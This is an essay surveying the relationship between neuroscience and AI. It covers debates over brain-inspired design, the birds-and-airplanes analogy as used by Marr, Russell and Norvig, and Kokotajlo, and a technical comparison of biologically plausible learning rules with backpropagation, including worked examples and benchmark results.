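Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, and three colleagues argued in 2017 that neuroscience was still contributing to AI. One of their examples was the program that learned to play dozens of Atari games by storing its recent experiences and training on random samples of them, much as the hippocampus seems to replay recent events during rest. Another was a method that protects old skills by slowing changes to the weights that matter most for them, an idea taken from research on how synapses stabilise. The networks in both examples still learned by backpropagation.

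In 2023 Zador and 26 co-authors, including LeCun, Bengio and Hawkins, went further. They claimed, as quoted in Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI*, that neuroscience "has long been an essential driver of progress" in AI, and that faster progress requires investment in basic research across the two fields. Zador's later article in The Transmitter, *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, highlights data efficiency, energy use and the ability to balance several goals. For example, cortical neurons fire only about once every ten seconds, and up to 90% of spikes can fail to pass a signal across a synapse. Brains tolerate that noise, whereas digital chips use a lot of energy to prevent it. But Zador admits that nobody really understands how to build networks that compute with so few spikes. These are good reasons to study the brain, but they are weaker evidence that neuroscientists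 already have methods AI developers are neglecting.

The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano is more sceptical in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. He grants that AI borrowed several ideas, such as storing information in the strengths of connections. But around 2015 the obvious way to handle language was a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another as neurons do, and in 2017 the transformer turned the field away from that design. A basic transformer has no such loops. It tracks word order by attaching a position to each word, and extends its memory by adding its own output to its next input. Even its attention mechanism has little to do with human attention. The mechanism multiplies one set of activities by another, while a neuron, in the usual simplified picture, multiplies activities by synaptic strengths.

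Nicolò Fusi of Microsoft thinks recurrent networks are good enough to learn from the same data as transformers. In Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, he credits the transformer's success to letting information flow freely and to running efficiently on the available computers. If he is right, developers moved away from recurrent networks, the more brain-like design, for practical reasons, and better contact with neuroscientists would probably not have stopped them.

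The hardest question for Zador's side is whether anyone should spend millions on neuroscience experiments to improve AI. In 2016 the US intelligence research agency IARPA began MICrONS, a programme of about $100 million to map and record from a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, partly to improve machine learning. In slides published by the National Academies, a participant raised the question of spending and asked why the programme did not have a bigger effect on AI. The participant distinguished experiments from ideas, which cost little to try on a computer. Hassabis's examples are mostly ideas of this kind. Etter offers a partial defence, arguing that failures to use brain principles in AI often reflect how little we understand the biology.

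The argument was still going in October 2026. For The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analysed citations between the two fields. He found that the connection is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. Two replies in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* series dispute how to interpret this. According to one, citations miss the people who carried ideas from one field to the other. According to the other, the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising.

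Both replies have a point. Hinton's career would add little to a count of citations, and a shrinking share of an enormous field can still be a lot of work. The second reply also notes that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, since engineers can arrive at a similar design because it works.

### Cause or consequence

The timing gives this view some support. NIPS drifted away from neuroscience in the 1990s, long before deep learning took over, so the split can't simply be a result of deep learning's success.

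But deep learning was also marginal at NIPS. During the 1990s and 2000s many machine learning researchers preferred other statistical methods, such as support vector machines, and NIPS refused the 2007 workshop on deep networks. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio continued the research with a small group, supported in part by a Canadian research programme that started in 2004 and also included neuroscientists and psychologists. The people who made deep learning succeed were therefore among the machine learning researchers in closest contact with brain research.

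Neuroscience had more people and money than deep learning at the time. The Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting drew roughly 30,000 people in the early 2010s, although very few of them were trying to build AI. The Human Brain Project was promised €1 billion, far more than any deep learning laboratory had before 2012. Deep learning attracted large sums after AlexNet won. Within months, Google paid $44 million for a company consisting of Hinton and his two students. Attendance at NIPS surged later still. Deep learning's size today is largely a result of its success, so it can't explain how that success began.

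A more direct test is to look at people who knew both fields. O'Reilly knew both, but LEABRA stayed small. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience, but his company's best-known systems learned by backpropagation. Numenta has spent two decades trying to turn neuroscience into algorithms. Its chief technology officer, Subutai Ahmad, told Microsoft Research that "none of us thought it would take as long as it did". None of them produced a brain-like system that could compete with deep learning, despite knowing both fields.

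The split probably caused delays. Bartunov and colleagues tested several brain-plausible learning rules on ImageNet in 2018, six years after AlexNet, and most of that team worked in deep learning. A more united field might have run the test sooner. But the rules did badly, so testing them earlier would mainly have shown that a workable algorithm was missing.

### Attempts to rejoin the fields

Contact between the fields has increased again. Zador reports that artificial neural networks, which had faded from computational neuroscience, are once more a major influence at COSYNE. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, who has worked in both fields at Google, Meta and Stanford. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience first and that neuroscience may help AI in return in the long run.

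Some of the new programmes are large. In 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative gave Harvard $500 million for the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together. Much of its research analyses deep networks or uses them to study brains, so the institute is a weak test of whether a brain-like alternative can work. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation provided about $20 million for an institute led by Columbia University. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit founded by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, funds neuroscience alongside work on AGI.

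The Thousand Brains Project is a better test, because it is trying to build the alternative. It began inside Numenta in 2024, with about $2.7 million over two years from the Gates Foundation, and later became a separate nonprofit. It is named after Hawkins's theory of the cortex. In Ahmad's description, the cortex consists of roughly 100,000 similar columns, each of which learns its own model of the part of the world it senses, and the columns then vote on what is there.

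The project's software, Monty, imitates this with modules that move a simulated sensor over an object and record which features it detects at which locations. In 2025 its developers reported that Monty could recognise 77 household objects and work out their orientation, after far less training than a standard deep network needs. It could also learn new objects without forgetting old ones, which is difficult for deep networks. These results are not directly comparable with ImageNet scores, because Monty moves around three-dimensional models instead of classifying single photographs.

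## The view that copying the brain was the wrong aim: birds and airplanes

The Thousand Brains Project still bases its design on the anatomy of the cortex. Many AI researchers think that is the wrong place to start, and they usually argue by analogy with flight. They say inventors spent centuries imitating feathers and flapping, and succeeded only when they understood lift and control. On this view, brain modellers fell behind because they copied the brain's anatomy without understanding the principles that make intelligence work.

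### Early versions of the argument

The neuroscientist David Marr used the bird comparison in his book *Vision* (1982), though he wanted to explain the brain rather than build a machine. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". He argued that feathers make sense only once we understand aerodynamics.

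In 1987 Masoud Yazdani and Blay Whitby used the comparison to propose a science like aerodynamics for AI, one that would look for general laws of intelligence in both people and machines. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence: Building Birds out of Beer Cans*, was a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program could be enough to give a machine a mind.

The best-known version of this analogy is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). They say that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and learned about aerodynamics. They add that aeronautics textbooks don't define the field's goal as building machines that fly so much like pigeons that they could fool other pigeons.

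They were criticizing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, written the same year, Hayes and Kenneth Ford called passing it "not a sensible goal" for AI. In the abstract of a later talk (Auburn University, 2019), Ford says the test misdirected AI much as feathers and flapping misdirected early attempts at flight.

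Imitating a person's conversation is very different from copying a person's neurons. Language models hold human-sounding conversations without using spiking neurons, and Blue Brain's simulations of brain tissue were never meant to pass as human. Using the analogy against biologically grounded architectures therefore extends the original argument and needs its own defence.

### What the analogy supports

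Applied to brains, the argument runs as follows:

1. Flight depends on principles that apply to any wing, natural or artificial.
2. Engineers built airplanes by learning those principles, not by reproducing birds.
3. Intelligence also depends on principles that apply to any system that has it.
4. Engineers should therefore look for those principles instead of reproducing the brain.

People use the analogy of birds and airplanes to defend three separate claims: that copying the brain is unnecessary, that it is inefficient, and that studying the brain is useless.

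The analogy does support the claim that copying the brain is unnecessary, since a single airplane is enough to prove that flight doesn't require feathers. Language models are now more direct evidence, because they carry out days of software engineering without local learning rules or a cortex-like structure. This evidence doesn't settle whether the abilities machines still lack will require something more brain-like.

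The evidence that copying is inefficient is mixed. Wood (2006) reports in *An Ornithopter flies, Davinci's 500-year-old dream realized in Canada* that James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto, after more than 30 years of work, got a full-sized, piloted flapping aircraft to fly for 14 seconds and rise about six feet. The Wrights' first powered flight lasted 12 seconds in 1903, so flapping aircraft took about a century longer to reach a similar duration. For very small aircraft, however, flapping may be the better design. George Washington University's *Data-driven Controls of a Flapping Wing UAV* explains that fixed and rotary wings rapidly lose lift relative to drag as they shrink, and that flapping wings can be more agile and use less energy.

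The computing resources needed to copy a brain similarly depend on the hardware. By the estimates given earlier, emulating a brain's spiking neurons on a conventional computer takes about 1,000 times as many operations as matching its abilities would. Chips designed for spikes reduce this overhead for some networks.

The people who worked out how to fly had studied birds closely, so the history of flight does not support the claim that studying the brain is useless.

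### What the Wright brothers took from birds

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured birds' wings and tested curved surfaces on a rotating arm. He published the results in *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* (1889). He then made about 2,000 glides on birdlike wings, steering by swinging his body, until a crash killed him in 1896.

The Wrights wanted a better means of control. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a letter in which Wilbur Wright describes how a bird twists one wing tip up and the other down, becoming "an animated windmill" that rolls about the line from head to tail. He had already tried the idea on a kite and planned to build it into a glider. Orville remembered things differently, writing in 1941 that he could think of nothing the brothers had first learned from birds. By his account, they had worked out principles and then watched to see whether birds used them. He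 compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, which is much easier once you know what to look for.

For lift they needed numbers. Engineers of the time calculated it as:

L = k · S · V² · C

L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet and V the airspeed in miles per hour. C is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the wind, and k is a constant for the pressure of air, which most engineers took to be 0.005. For a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with C at 0.5, the formula predicts 300 pounds. In July 1901 Wilbur wrote in his diary that the brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had expected from Lilienthal's figures for C.

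In late 1901 the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. They concluded from their experiments that k was closer to 0.0033, which cuts the lift in the example to 198 pounds but explains only part of the shortfall. The tests also showed that long, narrow wings worked better than the short, broad ones they had been using. The brothers could not have corrected the constant by watching birds, but wind tunnel tests alone would not have led them to twist the wings. Later builders replaced the twisting with hinged flaps called ailerons, which roll an aircraft on the same principle.

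The Wrights also kept the wing. ai dan, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that airplanes are more like birds than blimps, and that AI is likewise more like a brain than an ordinary algorithm. By this reasoning, deep learning only partly ignored biology. It kept networks of simple neuron-like units and, for vision, layers of feature detectors, but dropped spikes and most anatomy. AI's closest equivalent to a blimp is the older tradition of hand-written logical rules, which owed almost nothing to neurons and also fell far behind.

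### How intelligence differs from flight

The Wrights could put a model wing in a tunnel and measure its lift. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for general intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one of the best-known definitions in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment it might face, and V is the total reward it can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. The sum covers every environment a computer could generate. No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can measure Υ exactly. Many researchers also doubt that it captures what they mean by intelligence.

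This weakens the premise that intelligence has principles like those of flight. It may have some, but nobody has found a theory of intelligence as useful as the lift equation. Deep learning's developers worked without one and found out mostly by experiment which networks would become capable. Their success is evidence that engineers don't need to copy brains, but only weak evidence that they must understand intelligence before they can build it.

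Birds are also still better than aircraft at some things. The BIRD Lab at the University of California, Davis, studies them to find out which features would be useful in aircraft. The lab's *Mission & Vision* calls this "bio-informed" design, which uses the underlying biological principle, as opposed to "biomimetic" design, which copies biology. Some engineers build copies to find the principle. LabOnline's *Bio-inspired robotic bird has stable flight in its sights* describes a robotic replica of the nankeen kestrel, one of the steadiest fliers among birds.

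Brains likewise learn from far less data than deep networks and probably use less energy for many tasks, although *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) criticises comparisons based only on power consumption. In Quanta Magazine (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb contrasts artificial networks with nervous systems, which he says "aren't wired up like that at all". The computational neuroscientists in the article mostly accept this but still expect biological strategies to make AI more efficient.

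### Which level to copy

Marr's book also helps clarify what "copying the brain" means. He distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. A cash register computes sums because that is the right way to combine prices. Its algorithm might add the digits from right to left and carry. Its hardware might be gears or transistors, and either could run the same algorithm.

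Flight isn't information processing, but it has rough counterparts:

| Level | Cash register | Flight | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does, and why | Adds prices to find the total owed | Produces enough lift and stays balanced | Finds the changes that will improve its results |
| The algorithm or method | Adds digits from right to left and carries | Gives one wing more lift than the other in order to roll | Backpropagation, or whatever rule the brain uses |
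| The hardware | Gears or transistors | Feathers and muscle, or cloth and wire | Synapses, or GPUs |

The birds-and-airplanes argument is a strong one against copying hardware in the hope that the other levels will follow. Blue Brain did roughly that when it reproduced the ion channels and cell shapes of rat cortex. The argument is much weaker against copying an algorithm. Someone who believes in a cortical learning algorithm, a common procedure by which the cortex learns, may be happy to run it on GPUs. They agree with Russell and Norvig that engineers should look for principles, and expect to find some of them in the brain.

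The dispute is about which of Marr's levels to copy, and whether anyone can learn the brain's algorithm without studying its hardware in detail. The levels are not fully independent. A synapse has access only to nearby signals, which is why Grossberg and others doubted that the brain could run backpropagation. Hardware also affects how well a copied algorithm performs, since a method that suits sparse spikes can waste most of a GPU's computing capacity.

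The wrong-aim view explains the gap best for the large tissue simulations. It fits LEABRA and SoftHebb poorly, because both fell behind even though they left out most of the brain's physical detail and copied ideas about how it learns, the kind of borrowing that worked for the Wrights. Their designers may have chosen the wrong principle, or an incomplete one.

### Kokotajlo's version of the analogy

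The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the analogy for a different purpose in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He argues against the view that advanced AI must be far away because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. He calls these properties "almost zero evidence" that building such AI will be difficult.

He asks us to suppose that a fairly simple network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long, would be enough to match human abilities. Evolution would still favour instincts and specialised circuits that got the same abilities from a smaller brain and less experience. A brain ten times larger would need far more energy and make birth harder, and an animal with a childhood ten times longer would be much more likely to die before adulthood. We should therefore expect the brain to be complex whether or not a simple design would work.

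Kokotajlo presents the dispute as a dialogue that pairs each objection to AI with one a sceptic could have raised about flying machines in the late 1800s. For example, nobody then understood how birds soared for miles without flapping. He concludes that anyone who cites a property of the brain as an objection must show that advanced AI needs it and that developers won't soon work out how to provide it. He sketches a respectable argument that AI needs to learn from little data and won't be able to for decades. But he suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about the energy efficiency of birds, which airplanes turned out not to need.

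He also claims that engines determined when people first flew. He guessed that airplanes would appear at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, and the data he and an assistant then collected fit this guess. He thinks insight and experiment decided who invented the airplane, but not in which decade. This is nearly the reverse of the textbook story, in which understanding aerodynamics made the difference. If Kokotajlo is right about flight, the lesson for AI is to get enough compute, whereas if Russell and Norvig are right, it is to find the theory, and neither requires copying the brain.

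Samuel Langley's failure shows that engine power alone was not enough. The Wrights' 1903 engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds. Langley's aircraft of the same year had a 52-horsepower engine that weighed only slightly more, but the aircraft fell into the Potomac on both attempts. Kokotajlo acknowledges that more power would not rescue a bad design, but writes that it would make a good one easier to find. His example of an easy design was a craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity. He later corrected the example, because a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft stable.

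Kokotajlo calls the precedent of flight weak evidence, and that seems right. Physicists have known for decades how fusion powers stars and which quantities matter, but there is still no commercial fusion plant. Flight may also be the easier problem, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. But his point about data has held up well so far, since language models have become very useful even though they need far more words than a child does.

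### Flapping Airplanes

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025, took its name from the analogy. Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith launched it publicly in January 2026. According to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026), it aims to build models that learn efficiently without massive datasets.

Two investors in Flapping Airplanes have described what the laboratory takes from brains. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* points out that people learn language and reasoning from a tiny fraction of the data that models use, and infers that there may be undiscovered ways of learning. Cahn's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, written for the venture capital firm Sequoia, calls the laboratory's name "a nod to a more biological notion of machine intelligence". Neither mentions spikes, local learning rules or the anatomy of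 the cortex. In Marr's terms, the laboratory has borrowed a goal from the brain, learning a lot from little data, and has left the algorithm and hardware open.

In October 2026 Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has no product yet and has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes software that coordinates work across many GPUs to train and run models. This software could make AI cheaper, but it has no particular connection to biology and does not test whether a machine can learn from as little data as a child does.

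## Whether brain-plausible learning rules can match backpropagation

Copying the brain's learning algorithm without its hardware requires a rule that a brain could run and that can train a deep network. The missing-algorithm view is unusually easy to test because researchers can train the same network with backpropagation and with a more biologically plausible rule, then compare the errors. They have been doing this on large datasets since 2018.

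*Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2024) turns the biological objections to backpropagation into five criteria for plausibility and concludes that no rule for training many-layered networks is yet fully plausible.

### Sending the error through different weights

Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, drops the requirement that the backward path copy the forward weights. The error travels back through a connection with a fixed, random strength. In the earlier two-connection example, the input was 1, the weights were 0.5 and 2, the output was 1 and the target was 2. Backpropagation gave the first weight a gradient of −2. With a fixed feedback weight b of 0.7, feedback alignment gives:

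(y − t) · b · x = −1 × 0.7 × 1 = −0.7

This has the right direction but the wrong size. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.57 instead of 0.7, and the output rises to about 1.17 instead of 1.44.

A random feedback weight could just as easily have been −0.7. The first step would then lower w₁, and the output would fall to 0.88. The network still learns. w₁ keeps falling until it is negative, which makes the middle unit's activity negative too. The usual rule for w₂ then lowers it until it is also negative. After 20 steps the weights are about −2.19 and −0.89, and their product, the output, is 1.95. The forward weight w₂ now has the same sign as the feedback weight. *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains that in a larger network the feedback only has to point, on average, within 90 degrees of the signal backpropagation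 would send.

Feedback alignment removes the weight transport problem, but it keeps the separate backward phase and still sends signed errors along a path that doesn't affect neural activity. A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error directly to every layer, so no layer has to wait for the ones above it.

### Sending back activities

Difference target propagation gives each layer a target activity instead of an error. It trains a feedback connection v to undo the forward one, recovering the middle activity h from the output y. In the example w₂ is 2, so the ideal v is 0.5. The target for the middle unit is:

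ĥ = h + v·t − v·y = 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1

A middle activity of 1 would produce an output of 2, so the rule changes w₁ to bring h closer to 1. The correction h − v·y matters when the inverse is imperfect. If v is 0.4 and both y and t are 1, the output is already right, but without the correction the middle unit would get a target of 0.4 and move away from its correct activity of 0.5. The correction keeps the target at 0.5.

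This method removes weight transport and lets each layer calculate its own error from two activities, but it keeps the separate phases. The original version also relied on a backpropagated gradient for the last hidden layer. Bartunov and colleagues eliminated that gradient in a simplified version.

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception in which higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones, and the mismatches drive learning. Modellers who use it to classify images usually run the predictions from input to output instead. For the small network, the total mismatch, or energy, is:

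E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(y − w₂h)²

On an ordinary forward pass, both terms are zero. To train the network, the modeller fixes y at the target of 2 and lets h settle at 0.9, where E is lowest. The mismatch is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 at the middle unit and 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at the output. Each weight changes in proportion to its input times the mismatch at its receiving end, which is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for w₁ and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for w₂. Both weights rise, as they would with backpropagation.

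Here the feedback changes neural activity, which answers one of the two objections that Bartunov and colleagues consider serious. Whether the method also solves weight transport is less clear. Al Mubasher and Awad list the problem as solved, but the output mismatch acts on h through w₂ while h settles. Lv and colleagues say the method uses the forward weights in reverse, which seems the more accurate description of the standard version. Settling is also slow. Al Mubasher and Awad report that a version equivalent to backpropagation took about 100 times as much computation.

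Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, nudges the output towards the target instead of fixing it there. It adds the loss C to the energy, multiplied by a small number β. The network settles once without the nudge and once with it, and the weights change according to the difference between the two states, divided by β. Applied to the energy above, this makes the change in w₁ proportional to:

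2 / (1 + 5β)

With β = 0.1 the result is 1.33, and with β = 0.01 it is 1.90. As the nudge shrinks, the result approaches 2, the change backpropagation would make. A modeller can get closer by also nudging the output away from the target and comparing the two nudged states, which gives 2.005 for β = 0.01.

The feedback again changes activity, and each connection needs only local signals. But the network has to settle into a stable state and keep track of which phase it is in, and in the usual form of the method, its two-way connections must have equal strengths. O'Reilly's LEABRA works in a similar way, but sets the output to the full correct answer.

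### Learning without feedback

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm of 2022 has no backward path. Each layer calculates a "goodness" G, such as the sum of its squared activities. It learns to make G high for real examples and low for false ones, such as an image with the wrong label attached. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and a threshold θ, the loss for each layer is:

L = −log σ(G_real − θ) − log σ(θ − G_false)

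In the two-connection network, the middle unit's goodness would be h², or 0.25. A real example would raise w₁ and a false one would lower it. This update doesn't use the second weight, so the rule doesn't need weight transport, and the network doesn't have to store its activities for a later backward pass. But a brain would need a supply of false examples and a signal to mark them as false. The update also doesn't take into account whether the middle unit's activity helps the output.

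In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how much accuracy a network loses when its layers learn from local signals. They divided a 12-layer image network into blocks and let gradients flow within blocks but not between them. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 53.02% accuracy when every layer was its own block, 67.57% with four blocks of three layers, and 78.74% with all twelve layers in one block. Ordinary backpropagation reached 85.67%. They attribute the lost accuracy partly to layers changing one another's inputs as they learn. They also find that deeper layers come to respond in much the same way to every image, so later layers receive little information that distinguishes one image from another.

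### The 2018 test on ImageNet

Bartunov and colleagues ran the first serious test of brain-plausible learning rules at scale. Some versions of feedback alignment and target propagation came close to backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. There, the network's top prediction was wrong for 71.43% of test images after training with backpropagation, 93.08% with feedback alignment, and 98.34% with the best version of target propagation, which is little better than random guessing.

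The team used locally connected networks instead of convolutional ones. Convolutional networks share weights between units, which would require real neurons to copy one another's synapses, and they have no known way to do this. In a locally connected network, each unit takes input from a small patch and has its own weights. Even backpropagation did worse on these networks than on an ordinary convolutional network, where its error was 63.93%.

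The team chose architectures that suited target propagation and tuned each method separately, but still found the results sensitive to these choices. They suggested that deeper networks might need more careful tuning. Years of engineering had also adapted standard network designs to backpropagation. They wrote that it would be premature to conclude that target propagation could not work on ImageNet.

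### Better feedback weights

Later the same year, Xiao and colleagues trained standard convolutional networks with a rule called sign-symmetry, in which each feedback weight has the same sign as the forward weight but not the same size. In the two-connection example, w₂ is positive, so a feedback weight of 1 would give −1 for the first weight.

ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of the network that won the 2015 ImageNet competition, had an error of 37.91% when trained with sign-symmetry and 33.14% with backpropagation. On a version of AlexNet, sign-symmetry did slightly better than backpropagation, with an error of 47.57% against 49.15%. Feedback alignment still had an error of 90.52% on ResNet-18, so the locally connected design was probably not the main reason feedback alignment failed in the earlier test.

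A brain using sign-symmetry would have to keep the signs of its forward and feedback connections matched. Xiao and colleagues don't claim that the brain is wired this way, but they suggest that chemical signals could guide growing axons into suitable pairs, and that this would be simpler if each neuron only excited or only inhibited its targets.

In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues trained the feedback weights too. One of their methods builds on a 1994 idea by John Kolen and Jordan Pollack, which is to change the forward and feedback weights by the same amount at every step and shrink both slightly. In the example, w₂ and b start 1.3 apart. Equal changes don't affect that difference, but if every step also shrinks both weights by 1%, it falls to about 0.06 after 300 steps. Each connection needs only the activity and the error at its two ends, not the strength of the other connection. In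 their other method, the weight mirror, neurons send noise forward and the feedback weights change according to the resulting correlations.

According to Al Mubasher and Awad, ResNet-50's error on ImageNet was 23.4% with the weight mirror, 23.9% with the Kolen–Pollack method and 22.9% with backpropagation. So by 2019, researchers could answer Grossberg's main objection with almost no loss of accuracy.

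### Deeper networks and language models

Learning rules that rely on the network settling into a stable state took longer to scale. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis, trained predictive coding networks with more than 100 layers on simple tasks and identified ImageNet and language models as the main remaining challenge. Within a year, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a 10-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. The correct label was missing from the network's top five predictions for 13.23% of images, compared with 12.2% with backpropagation.

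Part of their success came from nudging the output instead of forcing it partway to the target. The two approaches did about equally well on CIFAR-100, but nudging was clearly better on a small-image version of ImageNet. A method can therefore look adequate on an easy dataset and fall behind on a harder one.

Direct feedback alignment has improved too. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* that an early unit's effect on the output depends on what the later units are doing, so the right feedback differs from image to image. Fixed random weights can't adapt to those differences, so the team replaced them with a small trained network that estimates the feedback for each image. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network from 44.20% to 61.28%, compared with 69.22% for backpropagation. It raised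 the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 0.72% to 66.27%, compared with 73.58% for backpropagation.

However, these networks had three blocks, and the team used backpropagation inside each one. When they made the 32-layer network as local as their design allowed, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 50.45%, compared with 67.98% for backpropagation.

Language models show the same contrast between blocks and single layers. They are usually measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of increasing size on web text. At 7 million parameters, perplexity was 516 with forward-forward and 138 with backpropagation. At 124 million parameters, it was 258 and 28. The ratio grew from 3.7 to 9.2, so forward-forward became less competitive with scale.

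Learning in large blocks works much better. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided 24-layer language models into two or four blocks, and each block learned to predict the next word without receiving a gradient from the others. All the blocks used a read-only copy of the final block's output weights, which gave them a common way to represent words. A two-block model with two billion parameters averaged 45.8% accuracy on six standard tests, against 46.1% for end-to-end backpropagation. This is strong evidence that a language model can learn without one gradient passing through the whole network, but weak evidence for a brain-plausible rule, because ordinary backpropagation trained the 12 layers in each block.

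| Task and measure | Learning rule | Network | Result | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, first-guess error | Target propagation (Bartunov and colleagues) | Locally connected | 98.34% | 71.43% |
| ImageNet, first-guess error | Feedback alignment (Bartunov and colleagues) | Locally connected | 93.08% | 71.43% |
| ImageNet, first-guess error | Best forward-forward result listed by Al Mubasher and Awad | Forward-forward network; baseline is ResNet-50 | 73.79% | 23.79% |
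| ImageNet, first-guess error | Nonlinear direct feedback alignment (Lin and colleagues) | ResNet-32, three blocks | 38.72% | 30.78% |
| ImageNet, first-guess error | Sign-symmetry (Xiao and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 37.91% | 33.14% |
| ImageNet, first-guess error | Weight mirror (Al Mubasher and Awad) | ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet, top-five error | Equilibrium propagation (Kerjan and colleagues) | 10-layer predictive coding network | 13.23% | 12.2% |
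| Web text, perplexity | Forward-forward (Wu and colleagues) | Transformer, 124 million parameters | 258 | 28 |
| WikiText, perplexity | SOLO (Yin and colleagues) | Transformer, 2 billion parameters, two blocks | 21.57 | 20.93 |

### How much of the gap has closed

On ImageNet, learning rules that send each layer a good estimate of its own error have closed most of the gap with backpropagation, but rules that send no error back remain far behind. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that had matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or a GPT-class language model with similar compute. The network trained by Kerjan and colleagues isn't a counterexample, because its output error still spreads back through the layers as they settle.

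This pattern supports a narrower version of the missing-algorithm view. Exact weight symmetry matters much less than critics of backpropagation had feared, but networks do seem to need detailed information about how each layer affects the output, which Hebbian and spike-timing rules don't provide. Brain modellers have had a way to supply that information without weight transport since 2019, but it has not led to a brain-like system with abilities close to a language model's. Engineers had little reason to adopt it, because on a GPU it does the same job as backpropagation but takes more steps.

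Even the best of these rules are still biologically unrealistic in several ways. Akrout's methods send signed errors along a separate path, and equilibrium propagation needs distinct phases. The successful ImageNet networks also use continuous activities instead of spikes, share weights across the image and learn from a correct label for every photograph.

Engineers usually train a network with memory by backpropagation through time, which stores the network's whole recent history and works through it in reverse. A brain could hardly do this. E-prop, the partly local rule that learned two Atari games, instead keeps a fading trace of recent activity at each synapse, and a later error signal converts the trace into a change in strength. Nobody has made e-prop competitive with a transformer on language. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) presents a language model with brain-like features and reports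 a preliminary attempt to train it without backpropagation through time. The model kept some ability to produce language but could no longer match concepts between languages when translating.

Some researchers compare trained networks with brain recordings, because a learning rule could match backpropagation's accuracy without being the one the brain uses. Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, trained a predictive coding network on video, with learning confined to each level of the hierarchy. In 14 comparisons with two standard vision models, its activity was significantly closer to that of human visual cortex in seven and significantly less close in none. But two versions that followed the classic theory more closely, by subtracting each prediction from the input, did worse than the standard models in 21 of 28 comparisons. The results are encouraging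 for local learning, but they somewhat weaken the case for the classic form of predictive coding.

### Where another rule could be better

The clearest practical advantage so far is in memory and speed. With backpropagation, early layers must hold their activities until the error returns from the end of the network, whereas SOLO's blocks can release theirs sooner. Yin and colleagues used the freed memory to process larger batches, and trained up to 1.44 times as fast as the best backpropagation run that divided the network across chips in the same way. Lin and colleagues estimate that their rule could make the backward part of each training step 4.4 times faster for a 32-layer network if all the layers updated in parallel.

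Energy savings are less certain. Direct feedback alignment suits optical hardware because scattering light can multiply a vector by a fixed random matrix. Lin and colleagues cite an optical system that was faster and more energy-efficient than backpropagation on conventional hardware. With equilibrium propagation, an analogue circuit could in principle settle through its own physics, but physical demonstrations have been very small. Kerjan and colleagues ran their ImageNet network on GPUs and say it is unclear whether hardware could run it efficiently.

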